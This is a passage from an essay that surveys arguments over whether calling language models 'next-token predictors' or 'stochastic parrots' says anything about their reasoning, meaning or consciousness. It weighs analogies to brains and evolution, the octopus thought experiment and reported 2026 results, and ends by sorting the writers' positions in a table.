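In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that calling an AI "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either, and a monk can choose celibacy. Similarly, training a network to predict tokens can produce internal calculations about something else, such as arithmetic.

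Alexander also compares training to how a person learns during their life. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register next and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. Someone who has learned that tigers pounce can better predict what a tiger will do. A child learns addition partly because it helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", although Alexander admits that this is an oversimplification. He considers predictive coding a closer parallel to next-token training than evolution, which he compares to the AI companies that choose how to train the model.

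The low-level details look odd in both language models and brains. Claude counts characters using twisting curves in six dimensions, and Alexander cites research that found doughnut-shaped patterns in the activity of brain cells that track location. People don't notice those patterns when they think about where they are.

Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, makes a related argument without relying on any theory of learning. At the lowest level, a brain only passes on electrical and chemical signals, and no single neuron reasons. If "it only predicts tokens" proved that a model can't reason, "it only passes on signals" would prove that people can't either. People do reason, so the inference is invalid.

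Critics can accept this and still ask for evidence, because an invalid argument may have a true conclusion and there are other grounds for thinking that people reason. The comparison with evolution shows only that a simple objective can produce a thinker. Selection for reproduction also produced animals that can't do algebra, such as jellyfish, and fitting a next-word predictor can produce just a table of counts. Whether a particular model does anything like thinking depends on what is inside it. The study of character counting supports Alexander's view better than either of his analogies does, because it examined the model itself.

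Brains and models may also differ in an important way, which is how they learn. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (Programmable Mutter), the political scientist Henry Farrell describes a view, associated with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that compares language models to writing, libraries and internet search. On this view, a model compresses and passes on what people have found out, but it has no direct contact with the physical world, so it can't learn by experimenting. Children are better at discovering new causal relationships because they can try things and watch what happens, which a model can't do in pre-training because its training text is fixed.

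Alexander concedes that the algorithms will differ in some ways and that some of these differences may be important. He attributes them to brains and models being trained on different prediction tasks. This doesn't answer Gopnik, because the difference in training is her point. A stronger answer is that language models now get some feedback from their own actions, such as test results for the programs they write during reinforcement learning. But most of this feedback comes from software, so this answer works better for programming than for learning about the physical world.

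Bender has a different, moral objection to some of these comparisons. Her lecture slides discuss the question "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" as a form of dehumanisation (Bender, 2025). Bender (2026) criticises an argument by the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who compared language models to Deafblind people to show that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts. She replies that he can't show that models have inner lives or relationships, and that the analogy demeans disabled people by likening them to something plainly not human. Her moral objection could be right whether or not brains and models compute in similar ways.

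### What systems did in 2026

Piper wrote her article in response to Tyler Austin Harper, who claimed in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that language models write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. According to Piper, Harper has kept promoting his piece as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. She calls statements like his "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely technically false but consistently mislead. Harper is right that the models guess the next word, but he needs a separate argument to show that this excludes thinking, since a person playing Shannon's letter-guessing game thinks in order to guess.

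Some claims about what language models cannot do have been specific enough to test. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls that Bender and Alexander Koller wrote in 2020 that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Later models complete it easily.

Gilestro reports a much harder test from 2026, in which Feng and colleagues gave a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think 700 open problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent produced apparently new solutions to five, which mathematicians confirmed were correct. Someone later formalised one of these in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was reproducing a solution from its training text.

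Five out of 700 is less than 1%, so the agent is far from being able to solve open problems in general, and some of the problems may have remained open because few people had tried them. But a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute a claim that something can never happen. If the five solutions are as new as they appear, they refute the claim that a system that outputs next tokens can only repeat solutions people have already written. They don't refute Gopnik's claim about experiments, because a mathematical proof requires no contact with the physical world.

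The result also can't show how much next-token training can achieve alone, because Gemini Deep Think had extensive post-training and the agent ran it inside additional software. Someone who thinks base models are severely limited could accept all five proofs and attribute them to the later training.

In a less spectacular example of her own, Piper used Claude to add about three dozen minor characters to a video game while she worked on her article. When the game crashed, she told Claude there was a screenshot on her desktop. Claude found the image, read the error message and fixed the fault. This is quite close to Shanahan's example of the pot of water, since the system looked something up and acted on what it found. By his standard, the word "belief" is less misleading for a system with these tools than for a chatbot that only exchanges text.

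A reader of the same article had a worse experience. Claude added a major feature to the reader's project, but some of its bugs took so long to find that the exercise broke even at best. These two individual reports, about models from early 2026 or before, suggest that the models could write working code but not reliably. They aren't evidence of a fixed limit.

### Meaning and consciousness

A model could compute its answers in a sophisticated way without meaning anything by them. The Othello network keeps track of the board, so the mechanism claim is false of it, but this doesn't show that it understands what a disc is. Grzankowski and colleagues also separate the question of mechanism from the question of meaning. They point out that a parrot copies sounds and doesn't predict words, and that a system that predicts words might in principle use them with meaning.

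The best-known argument about meaning is a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, which Gomes and Shyam (2024) describe and criticise in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies. Bender and Koller argue that however accurate its predictions become, the octopus will never grasp what the words mean, because it has never encountered the things they refer to.

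Gomes and Shyam reply that knowledge doesn't require direct contact with its subject, because existing knowledge can serve as evidence for new knowledge. For example, historians know from texts that Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, though none alive today saw it. People wrote those texts in response to the world, so the texts contain information about it. Gomes and Shyam conclude that saying a model "only predicts tokens" or calling it a "stochastic parrot" doesn't establish a basic limit on what it can know. They add that their argument doesn't show that current systems have any particular ability.

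But historians, unlike the octopus, have seen rivers and soldiers, and can use that experience to interpret what they read. The main question is whether enough text can make up for the lack of such experience, and better predictions alone won't answer it. Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when an islander under attack by a bear asked for help making a weapon from sticks. Language models can answer such requests, but their training text mentions many bears and weapons, while the cable may have carried no messages about either. The octopus might therefore fail only because it had too little text.

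Gilestro sets aside the separate question of consciousness and defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, especially new ones. He argues against critics who accept everything a model does but insist that it lacks "real" understanding. If real understanding makes no difference to the probability of any test result, someone who starts out 50% confident that a model has it will still be 50% confident after every test. Gilestro therefore asks these critics to name in advance evidence that would change their minds.

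This demand is reasonable when the dispute is about ability. He accepts that several objections can meet it, including the objection that a model's words aren't connected to perception and action, which researchers could investigate in systems with cameras. The demand is harder to apply to consciousness. People have evidence of their own experience that no outside test provides, and pain would matter even if nobody else could detect it. Shanahan calls consciousness a far trickier case than belief. Piper suspects that some people who talk about token prediction really mean that AI isn't conscious, and asks why they don't argue for that directly. The format of a model's output can't settle whether the model is conscious.

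### Where opponents talk past each other

The table sorts the main positions by the four claims. Where a writer doesn't discuss a claim in these terms, the entry gives the closest reading.

| Position | Format | Training | Mechanism | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanahan | Asserts | Accepts | No position | Does not assert |
| Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Assert | Assert | Assert, on a common reading | Assert for meaning |
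| Salvaggio | Asserts | Accepts | Asserts | Asserts for some uses, but not for code |
| Gopnik's view | Accepts | Accepts | No clear position | Asserts for learning by experiment |
| Grzankowski and colleagues | Accept | Call it incomplete | Deny | Deny that they follow from prediction |
| Astral Codex Ten | Accepts | Accepts | Denies | Denies that they follow from prediction |
| The Argument | Calls it misleading | Calls it incomplete | Denies | Denies |
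| Gilestro | Accepts | Accepts | Denies | Denies that they follow from prediction |
| Gomes and Shyam | Accept | Accept | No clear position | Deny that they follow from prediction |

Grzankowski and colleagues quote Shanahan as a leading example of the view that language models are just next-token predictors, but he rejects that view in his reply. Both sides agree about what the model outputs and how pre-training works, and neither concludes from this that the systems can do little. They differ mostly in emphasis. Shanahan worries that people who forget how a system works will expect too much of it, while Grzankowski and colleagues worry that focusing only on how it works will leave too much unexplained.

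Piper and the reader who told her that language models are next-token predictors at every stage misunderstand each other. She disputes that next-token prediction fully describes how the models are trained, while the reader is describing the form of their output, so both can be right.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" makes such misunderstandings easier. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven claims that people make with it, ranging from the claim that a model is a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on a fixed number of previous ones, to the claim that it lacks a soul. One person may call models stochastic parrots because they can't be accountable for their statements, and another because their apparent reasoning is brittle. New evidence about reasoning would be relevant only to the second claim. A person can also switch claims when the first is challenged, perhaps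 without noticing.

The post treats the Markov claim as refuted, but this depends on what the claim means. If a model can use only the last 1,000 tokens, its sampled text is a Markov chain in the strict sense, because nothing earlier can affect the next token. In this sense the claim is true, and it is a version of the format claim. The research on internal structure refutes a different claim, that the model works like a stored table of which tokens follow which. One commenter doubts that the 2021 paper claimed this, and reads it as saying only that models without post-training predict tokens from the preceding text.

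Some disagreements shrink once people specify which system they mean. Mitchell exempts larger AI systems from the parrot label, and Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* uses "stochastic flocks" instead for systems of agents. Gilestro, who argues against the critics, makes his strongest claims about deployed systems with tools and memory, and very few about base models. A critic thinking of a base model and an enthusiast thinking of Claude Code could therefore argue over whether "the model" is just auto-complete while agreeing about both systems.
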